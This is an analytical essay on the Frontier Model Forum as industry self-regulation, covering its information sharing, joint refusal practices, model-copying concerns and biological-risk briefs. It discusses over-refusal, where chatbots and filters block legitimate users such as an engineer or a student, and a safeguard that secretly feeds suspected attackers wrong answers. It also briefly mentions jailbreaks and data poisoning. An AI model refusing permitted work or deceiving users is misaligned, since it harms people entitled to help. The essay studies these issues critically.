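# The Frontier Model Forum and joint hazard rules: judging AI developers' collective self-regulation

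## What the Frontier Model Forum is and what private regulation means

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These competing AI developers use it to share information about severe risks from their most capable models and to write common practices for handling those risks. The Forum works mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and on advanced cyberattacks. Its documents cover questions such as which tests a developer should run before releasing a model and which results call for stronger protection. No legislature or regulator created the Forum, and no public authority adopted its practices.

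When six competitors develop common practices for dangerous requests, they may be doing safety work, making rules for other people, colluding, or doing more than one of these at once. The same document can contain sound advice on preventing a biological attack, limit what millions of customers can get from a chatbot, and relieve the six companies of competing over who refuses least. One argument in the Forum's favour is that wide participation gives its practices authority, because a rule that the leading developers agree on reflects the knowledge of the field. The argument against it is that the same wide participation leaves customers with nowhere else to go, as a cartel's rule would.

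### Founding, members and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint statement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, lists four objectives: advancing safety research, identifying best practices, sharing knowledge with governments and academics, and supporting useful applications such as early cancer detection. The companies also promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" and said they would consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design.

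The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* no longer includes the objective about useful applications. It lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry exchange information. The Forum's description of its governance includes an executive director, Chris Meserole, and an operating board of representatives from the member firms, but not the advisory board.

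Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. According to the Forum, both had to show that they were deploying frontier models or building toward them, and that they had a record of building in protections against harm. Membership seems to have stayed at six firms since then. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026, names the same six, and the news list in the Forum's *Publications* includes no later arrival or departure. In November 2026 the Forum released a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported the release on 10 November. The Forum's announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, includes endorsements from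 executives at five member firms but none from Meta. This is only weak evidence that Meta has left, so six remains the best count.

Member fees pay for the Forum. Its first tax return, republished by Siviq, covers the year to June 2024 and shows $2 million in dues and about $1.03 million in spending. Legal fees took $202,278, roughly a fifth of the spending, which is a lot for an organisation that hired its first employee below the executive director only in March 2024. Revenue rose to $3 million the following year, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Those totals would fit an equal fee of $500,000 a firm, with four founders paying in the first year and six members in the second, though this is an inference.

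The Forum also manages a larger sum, the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which the four founders and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023 to pay for research. The Forum took over its management after the Meridian Institute, which had run it, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The fund has paid out more than $9 million in two rounds of grants. One grantee, the biosecurity group SecureBio, built a 322-question test of how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses.

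The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, a US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce, not charities. Business leagues may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it, and Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific measures. The Forum does answer official requests for comment, and sent five responses to US government bodies between September 2024 and March 2026.

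### Who sits on the board and who may join

Each voting member can appoint one director, according to the tax return that Siviq republishes. The directors from member firms spent an average of one hour a week on the role in the first year. The return also lists four of the five directors at the time as independent, but on the American tax form the word concerns payments and transactions between a director and the organisation itself, so a senior employee of a member firm can qualify.

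By the end of 2025 the board had six company representatives. Those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles. Microsoft sent its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon sent a director from its cloud business. No customers, outside scientists or public officials had seats. Outsiders do take part below board level. For example, the group on biological risk met regularly with biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies, and those meetings informed three of the Forum's briefs.

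That group is one of the Forum's workstreams. The Forum listed four in its annual report: biological risk, cyber risk, the security of the AI systems themselves, and frontier AI frameworks. These frameworks are published policies in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. In 2026 the Forum added a fifth workstream, on nuclear risk. By the end of July 2026, the workstreams and the Forum's staff had produced 18 issue briefs and five technical reports.

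The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out three groups of conditions for joining. A firm must prove that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a safety record, meaning it publicly acknowledges the risks of such models, publishes guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks, supports outside research, and has review processes that could delay or suspend a release. It must also take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

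The Forum has widened its definition of a frontier model. The founders' definition covered models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", which on a literal reading no existing model could satisfy. The current definition covers any model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a developer some months behind the leaders can qualify. The Forum says it chose the wider definition to include more of the organisations that could contribute. All six members are nonetheless large American companies.

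### What the Forum can make anyone do

The Forum publishes documents, convenes experts and carries information between companies. The information sharing is based on an agreement from March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that members may tell one another about jailbreaks, threats to their models and dangerous new capabilities. Some of what the Forum produces is not public. Its *AI-Cyber Workstream* explains that experts review cyber publications before release because such material can be an information hazard, a risk created by spreading true information.

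The Forum's accounts of its mission, governance and membership describe no right to inspect members' models, no fines, no procedure for expelling members and no duty on members to follow its issue briefs. Firms must meet conditions to join, but the accounts mention no later check that they still meet them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* and Meserole's testimony both make clear that even sharing information is voluntary. Eight of the 18 issue briefs are also labelled as tentative, with "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles.

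Other industry bodies go further. Members of the FMSB, which writes standards for wholesale financial markets, commit to follow the core principles of the standards relevant to their business and to maintain internal controls that implement them. They confirm this every year in a signed statement, according to the FMSB's *How We Do It*. The Forum has announced nothing comparable. Its information sharing also differs from incident reporting, in which information typically goes one way, from industry to an authority, according to a Forum summary sheet. Three of the Forum's six members are also planning a separate self-regulatory body modeled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). This suggests that they do not regard the Forum as equipped for that job.

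On the public evidence, the Forum has no power to compel its members, although unpublished bylaws or membership contracts could contain stricter terms.

The Forum's practices are more than harmless advice, because they can affect the public without the Forum enforcing them. The Forum cannot make Google change what Gemini will answer, but Google can, and anyone who uses Gemini then gets the new answer, whether or not they have heard of the Forum. Each member completely controls its own product, so a common practice reaches the public through the members that choose to adopt it.

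### One request, several kinds of rule

Suppose an engineer at a small water utility asks a chatbot to find a flaw in the utility's pump-control software and write code that exploits it. The engineer wants to convince the managers that they must replace the software. An extortionist could send the same words. This is a dual-use request, one whose answer could serve both legitimate work and serious harm. Meserole told the subcommittee that the cyber abilities of general-purpose models are inherently dual-use, and named water among the sectors where small operators have most to fear from attackers with AI.

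What the chatbot does next depends on the developer's hazard policy, its rules on which dangerous knowledge or help its models withhold, and from whom. The policy might let the model explain the flaw to anybody but write working attack code only for security professionals the developer has vetted. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme Meserole cites, similarly gives trusted defenders access to advanced capabilities. Developers carry out the policy through safeguards, measures that reduce misuse of a model, such as a check on the engineer's account or an automatic filter that stops attack code before it reaches the screen. At a higher level, the developer's frontier AI framework might commit the company to installing that filter as soon as tests show that the model can break into a well-defended network without human help.

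Self-regulation means that firms, alone or together, make rules for their own conduct. If the six members agreed on how to stop thieves from copying their models, they would bear most of the expense and inconvenience themselves. Private regulation is rule-making, monitoring or enforcement by non-state bodies that affects people beyond those who made the rules. If the same six firms all decided, based on a common document, to refuse attack code to anyone who hadn't been vetted, the engineer would be subject to a rule that neither the engineer nor the utility helped make. That would be a joint restriction, a limit on users that several developers adopt through a common body or document. The Forum can produce self-regulation in one brief and the basis for private regulation in the next, so each rule has to be classified separately.

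A standard-setting body, such as the FMSB, writes common specifications or practices for others to adopt. The Forum comes close, since it identifies practices and comments on official drafts, but it has no step at which a firm formally declares that it complies. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit competition among themselves, such as cement makers who fix a minimum price. The AI equivalent would be developers agreeing not to compete for security professionals by offering a more permissive service.

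Real cases will fall between these two. Firms that share a method for testing models can still compete on what they do with the results, but a shared list of things to refuse leaves them much less freedom, even if its drafters were thinking only about safety. Meserole asked lawmakers for clear guidance on what security information companies may exchange under antitrust law, so even the Forum's own director considers the boundary uncertain.

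Competition can also discourage both excessive and justified refusals. If one developer turns the engineer away and a rival does not, the first loses a customer. This discourages over-refusal, the refusal of requests that a developer's own policy would allow. But a developer also loses a customer when it rightly refuses the extortionist, who can change providers as easily as the engineer can. A joint restriction removes both pressures, so the fact that six firms refuse the same thing is weak evidence of whether they are right to refuse it.

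### Accepting a rule and having the right to make it

Arguments about the Forum often depend on which of two senses of "legitimacy" is meant. In the first, a rule is legitimate if people accept it and mostly follow it. In the second, it is legitimate if the body that made it was entitled to do so. Rules often have one kind of legitimacy without the other. Residents may obey for years a parking sign that a neighbour put up without authority, and most drivers may ignore a speed limit that a town council was fully entitled to set.

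The Forum has a fair amount of evidence that companies and officials accept it. Six rival firms have joined and none has announced that it is leaving. A House subcommittee invited its director to testify, and in February 2024 the Forum became a founding member of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. Acceptance by the engineer at the water utility is harder to judge. If the engineer keeps using a chatbot after a refusal, the engineer might agree with the rule, but might equally not know that a common rule exists, or have no alternative because every other provider refuses as well.

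It is harder to establish what entitles developers to make rules together. A single company can fairly easily claim the right to decide what its own product does, much as a locksmith may decline to teach lockpicking to strangers. The claim weakens when all the locksmiths in town decide together, because their decision determines whether anyone in town can learn at all. Theorists of regulation disagree about whether expert knowledge, the consent of those affected, a mandate from government or something else could make up for that.

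### The order of the checks

Anyone assessing the Forum should first trace a restriction to its source, because six firms can arrive at the same refusal independently, in which case there is no joint rule to judge. The next step is to read the rule itself, since recommending a test burdens users far less than recommending a refusal. The third is to look for alternatives, because a rule affects people much more when they cannot take their request to another capable provider. It makes sense to test the restriction against competition law only after these steps, because the result depends on both what the firms agreed and how much choice remains.

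Lawfulness does not give anyone a right to rule, so anyone judging the arrangement must also ask who had a say in it, and in particular whether the people who bear the restriction did. The record of similar bodies in other industries helps to show whether such arrangements tend to protect the public or mainly their members. The last question is what a regulator, a court or an independent auditor could correct, and how much their oversight would reduce speed and secrecy.

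## Tracing how shared information becomes a common restriction

Suppose the engineer at the water utility tries chatbots from three member firms, and all three refuse to write the attack code. The refusals could have started with one company finding a flaw in a model, an outside threat or a dangerous new ability, and sharing it with the other members under the Forum's information-sharing agreement of March 2025. Forum staff and company experts would then have turned the finding into a good-practice document or a set of test questions, and each company would have decided whether to change its own model.

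The three companies could also have arrived at the same refusal without discussing it, and the engineer cannot tell which happened. An outside observer can do a little better by examining each step from shared information to a common restriction and checking what evidence it leaves.

### What the companies agreed to share

The Forum announced the agreement, which every member signed, on 28 March 2025, after about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers. It covers three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, which are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (designed to make a model misbehave) and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. The second is threats, which are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to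 manipulate it. Members can share information about possible attackers and their methods. The third is capabilities of concern, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, or the capacity to act autonomously.

These categories of information affect users differently. A company that learns of a jailbreak will normally fix the safeguard that enforces an existing rule, so the extortionist loses a trick and the engineer is largely unaffected. News of a threat can lead a company to close an account. Information about a new capability is most likely to lead to a new limit, because the company has to decide who may still ask for what its models can now do.

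The Forum had first tested the exchange with material that companies were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on attackers who used its models, the Forum arranged for researchers at the other firms to hear about them.

A company may use the information it receives only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from 12 May, lists nine, each with a safety or security limit, including threat detection, model evaluations, safety research and better safeguards. Two of the nine lead fairly directly to refusals. A company may use shared material to generate artificial training examples that close known safety gaps, which is one way of teaching a model to refuse. It may also use the material to inform its internal policies, which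 include hazard policies. The list permits these uses but does not oblige a recipient to change a model.

The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. It has not explained how, or said whether lawyers monitor the exchanges or whether staff who plan products can see the information received. "Ensure" is also a strong word, given that Meserole asked Congress the following month for guidance on what companies may exchange. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden backdoors in AI models, concludes that the agreement lacks the legal protections needed for sharing sensitive competitive information.

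The text of the agreement would answer some of these questions, but the Forum has not published it. Its announcement, later updates and standing page on the subject (*FMF Information Sharing*) describe the agreement but do not reproduce or link to it. The lawyer Nicholas Felstead notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that very few details about how members exchange information are public.

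Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a signatory may keep a serious flaw to itself, what happens if it misuses what it receives, or how it can leave. They also cannot read the definition of a threat, which matters for the copying of models. For the engineer, the biggest gap is that outsiders cannot check whether any clause covers what companies do after sharing, such as consulting one another before they tighten or relax a safeguard. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the published text of the June testimony, Meserole (2026) calls the arrangement a voluntary "side agreement", which suggests that it is separate from the membership terms, but those are not public either.

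### From shared jailbreaks to documents about answers

The best public evidence that shared information feeds into common practices comes from the Frontier Model Forum itself. Its progress update of 16 February 2026, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged the information the agreement covers, including whole collections of jailbreaks. According to the update, the Forum had also drawn on the agreement to create resources that make dual-use prompts about biology and cybersecurity less risky. Among them are "emerging practice documents for model outputs" and datasets for testing models.

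A practice document for model outputs goes further than anything else the Forum has announced. Most of the Forum's published work concerns what developers do before customers use a model, while this document concerns the model's answers. If it sets out which parts of an answer about pump-control software a model should give and which it should withhold, it is effectively a common hazard policy, and the companies that follow it create a joint restriction. It could also do something milder, such as provide a shared vocabulary for sorting answers by risk and leave each company to decide what to withhold.

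The datasets could matter just as much, because testing how well a model handles dual-use prompts requires deciding what counts as a good response. If the scoring penalises a model for explaining the pump flaw, a team that wants a high score will train its model not to explain it. Several companies could end up with the same refusal without agreeing on a rule. The same kind of dataset could protect the engineer if it also contained legitimate requests and penalised models for refusing them. The Forum has released neither the prompts nor the scoring, so outsiders can't tell which kind it has built.

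In February the Forum said it aimed to share more about these resources later in the year. By late November 2026 it had published none of them. The Forum's publication list includes five issue briefs released after the update, on model copying, information sharing, the security of AI agents, testing in several languages, and agents that use biological tools. The brief on testing in several languages comes closest because it covers evaluations for the same hazards, but it is not the promised dataset. The Forum's November scale for rating jailbreaks does not specify what safeguards should block.

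The Forum may never have planned to publish all of this material. It also said in the February update that it wants to distribute some tools that are too sensitive to release publicly. Restricting access makes sense for an information hazard such as a list of borderline questions about viruses, with notes on which answers would help an attacker. But if members already use the documents on model outputs, their customers are subject to practices that they cannot read, let alone dispute. The Forum can work more openly, as it did when it published the jailbreak scale and invited outside comments until 21 December 2026.

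There is no public record of the planned pilot with outside developers either. In February the Forum intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". In the May brief it was still working to include them. In June Meserole named only the members as parties to the agreement, and the Forum's later publications and November news do not report a pilot. As far as outsiders can tell, the information is still shared among only six firms, which weakens the claim that these practices rest on wide participation.

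Outsiders can see only in outline how experts turn raw material into a finished document. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) grew out of discussions among experts from the member firms and presents its content as "emerging industry consensus". The Forum's annual report used the same phrase for a brief on biological thresholds. Anyone looking for a joint restriction needs to know whether the companies had each reached the same view before they met or reached it in the meeting, and the phrase fits both cases.

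The annual report also describes members working out together what to tell the public. A March 2025 brief sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers: public, shared only with trusted experts, and private. The Forum says the tiers reflect preliminary thinking across its member firms. The brief is a public, joint position on disclosure, but it does not govern what a chatbot will answer.

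### What each company does next

The Forum says that the exchange has produced concrete safety and security improvements across its member firms, but it has not named any. Neither the annual report nor the two accounts of the agreement from 2026 gives the number of items shared, the proportion that led to a change, or an example of a safeguard that a company changed as a result. These omissions are hard to interpret. They could mean that little happened, but companies also have sensible reasons not to disclose vulnerabilities they have just fixed.

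The companies' own policies do not fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores developers' published frameworks, gave one of them half marks for sharing information with industry peers and governments because its developer commits only that it "may" engage outsiders and will "aim to" share with authorities. Nobody could use such promises to establish that the developer had passed on a particular finding or acted on one.

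A common refusal could also begin outside the Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, which Felstead cites as an example of cooperation without an intermediary. Felstead thinks such direct relationships can support deeper collaboration and binding commitments, while a body like the Forum is suited to general principles and some exchange of information. Many developers also have voluntary channels to the US government, as Meserole told the subcommittee. So proof that two companies had coordinated a refusal, or that an official had asked both for it, would not show that the Forum was involved.

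The Forum can lead its members to act alike without creating a new restriction. Suppose it sends all six members the same jailbreak on Monday, and all six have blocked it by Friday. They acted alike because of the Forum, but they didn't need to agree on anything, and if each already prohibited attack code, none of them adopted a new limit. If the same message comes with a recommendation to stop explaining flaws in industrial software altogether, a company that follows it adopts a restriction from a common source, and its customers lose explanations they could get the week before.

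A company that rushes to build a filter against one jailbreak may also block the engineer's harmless questions. Six companies working from the same examples may all make this mistake, and their models would then over-refuse for the same reason, perhaps without anyone intending it.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

Some of these gaps would matter less if a public authority saw the same information, but the Forum's May brief shows why one may not. The brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. To illustrate all three, suppose an extortionist uses a jailbreak to get attack code and breaks into the water utility.

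Information sharing here means that the developer tells other developers how the jailbreak worked. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as a continuing exchange in several directions, in which participants usually share what they know before an event forces them to. Incident reporting means that the developer formally notifies a government body that a qualifying incident has occurred, within a set period and generally because a law, regulation or order requires it. Incident response is the work of stopping the attacker, limiting the damage and recovering. The developer's own technical, legal and security teams lead it in real time, and outside consultants or government agencies join them in serious cases.

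Only incident reporting has to reach a public authority, and the Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, as it told a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology two days after publishing the brief. A warning could therefore lead six companies to restrict their models without any official seeing it. The Forum also recommends that taking part in information sharing should not trigger a duty to report, because companies would otherwise share less. It is probably right about the incentives, since companies do hold back when candour can bring a penalty. But the recommendation would keep near-misses and early warnings, which often prompt new restrictions, in channels that officials see only by invitation.

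The Forum defines information sharing as an exchange of knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, but so far only six companies share information under its agreement. *AI Integrity* counts the absence of government as a weakness and proposes a different kind of centre that would bring together American security agencies, data centre operators and developers, including xAI, which is not a Forum member. That centre would include government officials but still not the engineer.

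### Model copying as a test of the boundary

A jailbreak threatens the public and earns nobody much money, so companies can share jailbreaks with each other without raising much suspicion about their motives. Copying models is a harder case. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers often do this to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from 23 February, covers people who covertly distill someone else's model, often in breach of its terms of use.

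On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models through distillation. The report relied on people familiar with the matter and called the collaboration rare. The Forum's brief on information sharing, published five weeks later, does not mention distillation. The Forum has not published any description of what the three companies exchange, which could be lists of accounts, patterns of suspicious prompts or something else.

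The safety argument for this exchange is real, because a student model can pick up the teacher's ability to write attack code while learning little about when to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum stresses this, and Meserole added in June that hostile states could use the copied abilities and that anyone can misuse a copy once its makers release it openly. The water utility is not much safer if three American chatbots refuse to help the extortionist but a downloadable copy of one of them agrees.

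The commercial argument is just as obvious. A competitor that learns from a company's answers spends little to get what the company spent a great deal to build. According to the Forum's brief, copiers target scientific reasoning, coding, image handling and general problem-solving, which are most of what these companies sell. The brief also counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside a company or under a permissive licence, so authorisation depends on the owner's consent, however dangerous the resulting model is.

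To separate the safety motive from the commercial one, suppose a start-up breaks a member's terms of service by training a tutoring model on its model's answers, but teaches the new model to refuse everything the original refuses. Most of the safety argument for sharing the start-up's details would be gone, while the commercial argument would remain. If members would still share those details with one another, they are at least partly protecting their market. If they shared details only about copiers that remove safeguards or seek hazardous abilities, safety would be enough to explain the sharing. The public evidence does not show which policy they follow.

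It is also unclear whether the March 2025 agreement covers this exchange. Copying could count as a threat, since that category includes unauthorised access. But a customer who pays for an account and then trains a model on the answers had permission to access the service and only broke the rules afterwards. Whether such a customer is a threat depends on a definition that outsiders cannot read. The nine permitted uses seem to exclude purely commercial ones, but that limit hardly restricts this exchange, because closing the copier's account serves both safety and profit.

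Ordinary users could feel the effects. Copiers ask a model to set out its reasoning, criticise an argument or explain how it would grade an answer, and so do teachers and researchers. The Forum acknowledges that every method it describes has harmless uses, which makes detection difficult. A researcher whom one company wrongly flags as a copier could face problems at several companies if they share such flags. If the effort succeeds, it will also weaken some of the cheaper models that a refused customer might otherwise use.

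A Senate bill, summarised by Senator Schiff's office in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would give developers a legal defence when they cooperate in good faith solely to address a covered security risk. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue that such a law would keep antitrust worries from deterring legitimate cooperation. In cases like the tutoring start-up, the defence would depend heavily on how "solely" was interpreted.

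### Telling an agreement from a common reaction

The campaign against copying also shows that timing is weak evidence of coordination. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a House committee a letter that Meserole cites as evidence of the danger of distillation, and Google published a threat report on the subject. Anthropic followed on 23 February, the day the Forum released its own brief. The three members and the Forum may have planned this together, or the companies may have noticed similar attacks on their own models and published when the others did because the subject was already getting attention.

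The table lists what an observer can find at each link in the path, and what would count as better evidence than timing.

| Link | What is public | What an observer must infer | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company finds a problem | Findings that the company chooses to publish | Everything it keeps private | Dated internal tests showing whether rivals had already found the same problem |
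| It tells other members | The signatories, the three categories and the nine permitted uses | What it shared, when, and who saw it | The agreement's text and a log of exchanges |
| Experts write a document or test set | Published briefs and reports | The content of unpublished documents, and who argued for what | Drafts, minutes and scoring instructions |
| Each company decides | Its framework, usage rules and announcements | Its reasons | Internal memos, above all any that make a change depend on what rivals do |
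| A user meets a refusal | The refusal, which anyone can try to reproduce | Which rule or filter caused it | The same prompts, run regularly on many developers' models |

Internal memos would be the most valuable evidence. A company that thinks attack code is too dangerous to hand out has a reason to refuse even if its rivals don't. If its managers write that they will refuse only if the others do too, they are looking for an agreement. So are managers who complain to a rival that has relaxed its rule. Such evidence normally comes out only through a leak, an investigation or a lawsuit.

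One lawsuit already raises a similar question, although it does not concern refusals. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports on a suit by AI users from Florida and California. They allege that four developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX) broke competition law by publicly agreeing to slow down their work on AI. Executives who say in public that everyone should slow down might be making an offer to their rivals or just stating an opinion about policy, and the plaintiffs have to persuade a court that it was more than an opinion.

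An observer without access to internal papers can still learn something from what the companies' models refuse to answer, especially from the oddest refusals. Six companies could easily decide separately to withhold instructions for making a nerve agent. But if all six companies' models explained flaws in lift controllers and refused to discuss the same flaws in pump controllers, a common document or test set would be a much better explanation than separate decisions. Even then, a shared test set would not prove an agreement, and models trained on similar material can have similar quirks.

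Comparing refusals across countries helps show whether a law is responsible. If a company's chatbot refuses the engineer in one country but answers an identical request in another, local law is a plausible cause. Refusals that appear everywhere at once suggest another cause, although a company may apply the strictest country's law worldwide for simplicity.

The most practical check is to compare members with developers outside the Forum. Both groups read the same published research, and many of them face the same laws. If members' models change in a specific way and comparable models from non-members do not, the Forum becomes a more likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because companies that join a safety body may already be more cautious. Observers should also start comparing soon, since the pilot would give some outside developers the same information as members.

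## Biological risk: what the common documents ask for

Five of the Forum's issue briefs deal only with biological risk. A developer could use them roughly in sequence to test a model, decide from the results whether it needs stronger protection, choose safeguards and work out what to tell the public. The newest brief adds advice on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using other software.

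A harmless question shows how much these documents settle. Suppose a biology student is growing human cells in a flask and moves some to fresh flasks every few days, a routine step called passaging. More cells die each time, and the student asks a chatbot why. Teaching and medical laboratories deal with this problem all the time, but someone trying to produce a virus also needs healthy cells, so the question is marginally dual-use.

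### Testing what a model can do

In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published a taxonomy that sorts biological safety evaluations by method and domain. The three main methods are benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators can run on many models. In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and adapt their prompts to the model's answers. A controlled study gives one group of people access to a model and compares them with a group that has only other resources, such as internet search.

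The domain is what the evaluation measures, which can be general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning (such as interpreting a graph), hazardous biological knowledge, or the ability to automate laboratory or weapons work. Hazardous knowledge means the detail someone would need at a particular step in creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release.

The student's question looks like general knowledge. But the Forum counts practical troubleshooting as hazardous knowledge when it helps build a weapon, and some troubleshooting advice is the same for harmless and harmful work. The taxonomy has categories for general and hazardous knowledge but no test for telling them apart, so whoever writes the benchmark has to decide where such a question belongs.

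The Forum presents the taxonomy as a step towards a preliminary consensus. The taxonomy does not specify which evaluations developers should run or what score should worry them. It defines safeguard evaluations as tests of how much harmful knowledge or ability remains once protections are in place, but has no matching category for harmless questions that the protections block. This omission matters to users, because a developer could run every kind of test on the list and still not know how often its chatbot refuses a student's harmless question.

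### From a test result to stronger protection

Developers link test results to safeguards through capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which their frameworks require stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) sets out the thresholds of all six member firms and finds that they share much the same core. The common criterion is whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources.

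This is the closest the published biological documents come to a common rule. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer should assess it further or add safeguards, but the threshold does not determine which questions those safeguards should block.

The firms also agree more on the wording than on how to measure it. The Forum acknowledges that "significant" is ambiguous and that each developer has to use its own judgement. The firms also compare their models against different baselines, which can affect the result, because a chatbot that adds little to today's internet might add a lot to the internet of 2021. In May 2025, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline, OpenAI used the tools of 2021, and Amazon used whatever was publicly available at the time.

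The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to rely on several kinds of evidence, but says that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. According to the comparison in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anthropic's policy has since stopped specifying in advance which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Companies can also restrict a model that has not reached the threshold. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper introducing a benchmark of refusals, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI applied their stronger biological classifications or protections to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Google judged Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below its critical level but added precautionary safeguards that the common definition did not require.

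### Choosing the safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards by five functions. Developers can limit what a model knows, for example by removing dangerous material from its training data. They can train it to refuse, monitor prompts and answers, or control who gets access. They can also support defences outside AI, such as the screening of DNA orders. The taxonomy also sorts safeguards by whether they change the model, change the system around it, or operate in wider society.

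The Forum marks only refusal training and automatic monitoring of prompts and answers as techniques that every member firm names in its framework. Some firms also name others, such as filtering training data or watching accounts for suspicious patterns. The Forum lists identity checks and special access for verified researchers as experimental or proposed.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that automatic filters may produce many false positives and block legitimate scientific questions. It also describes an experimental method in which the system secretly slows down for a suspected attacker or gives useless or wrong answers. It acknowledges that this could badly mislead legitimate users. The student could at least look elsewhere after a refusal, but could lose weeks of work by following bad advice that looked sincere.

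The Forum says the list is "not intended to be prescriptive" and makes no claim about which combination is best. It is firmer on testing, calling it critical to verify that safeguards work. It also asks developers to consider the downsides for research, privacy and performance, but doesn't say how much weight to give them.

The member firms have therefore agreed on two techniques but have not publicly agreed on what to use them against. One company could train its model to refuse only requests for help with weapons, another could train its model to refuse most virology questions, and both would fit the taxonomy. The Forum limits the taxonomy to severe, large-scale misuse, which clearly excludes a student's question about dying cells, but it doesn't ask companies to use the techniques only within that scope. The unpublished practice documents on model outputs may be more specific.

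### Who may see the evidence

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends how widely to share information from tests. A dangerous finding can move items marked "depending on results" to a more restricted tier.

| Tier | Who may see it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | The research question, scientific domain, outline of methods, participants' background, public benchmark methods and results, and limitations. Depending on results: the models tested, example tasks, method of analysis and main findings |
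| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | In-depth methods. Depending on results: full threat models (who might attack, and how), detailed analysis, and techniques used to bring out a model's abilities |
| 3. Private | Those responsible for protecting the model, such as its developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Training data and private datasets. Depending on results: specific vulnerabilities |

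The Forum describes these recommendations as "general rather than absolute". It favours wider sharing only when there is high confidence that no hazard will follow. Developers may share a vulnerability more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. The Forum reports that many experts wanted developers to publish the techniques that bring out a model's abilities. Because the experts did not agree enough, it kept these techniques in the second tier rather than recommending publication.

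Caution is reasonable because a report that named a model as especially helpful to attackers and poorly protected would tell them which chatbot to use. But it also keeps the people affected by a restriction from learning the reasons for it. If tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, the Frontier Model Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level. Crossing a threshold also prompts a company to tighten its safeguards, so users may get the least explanation just when the rules become stricter. The student might read that a model is "high risk" without learning what kind of help led to that label, and could hardly argue that advice on dying cells was irrelevant to it.

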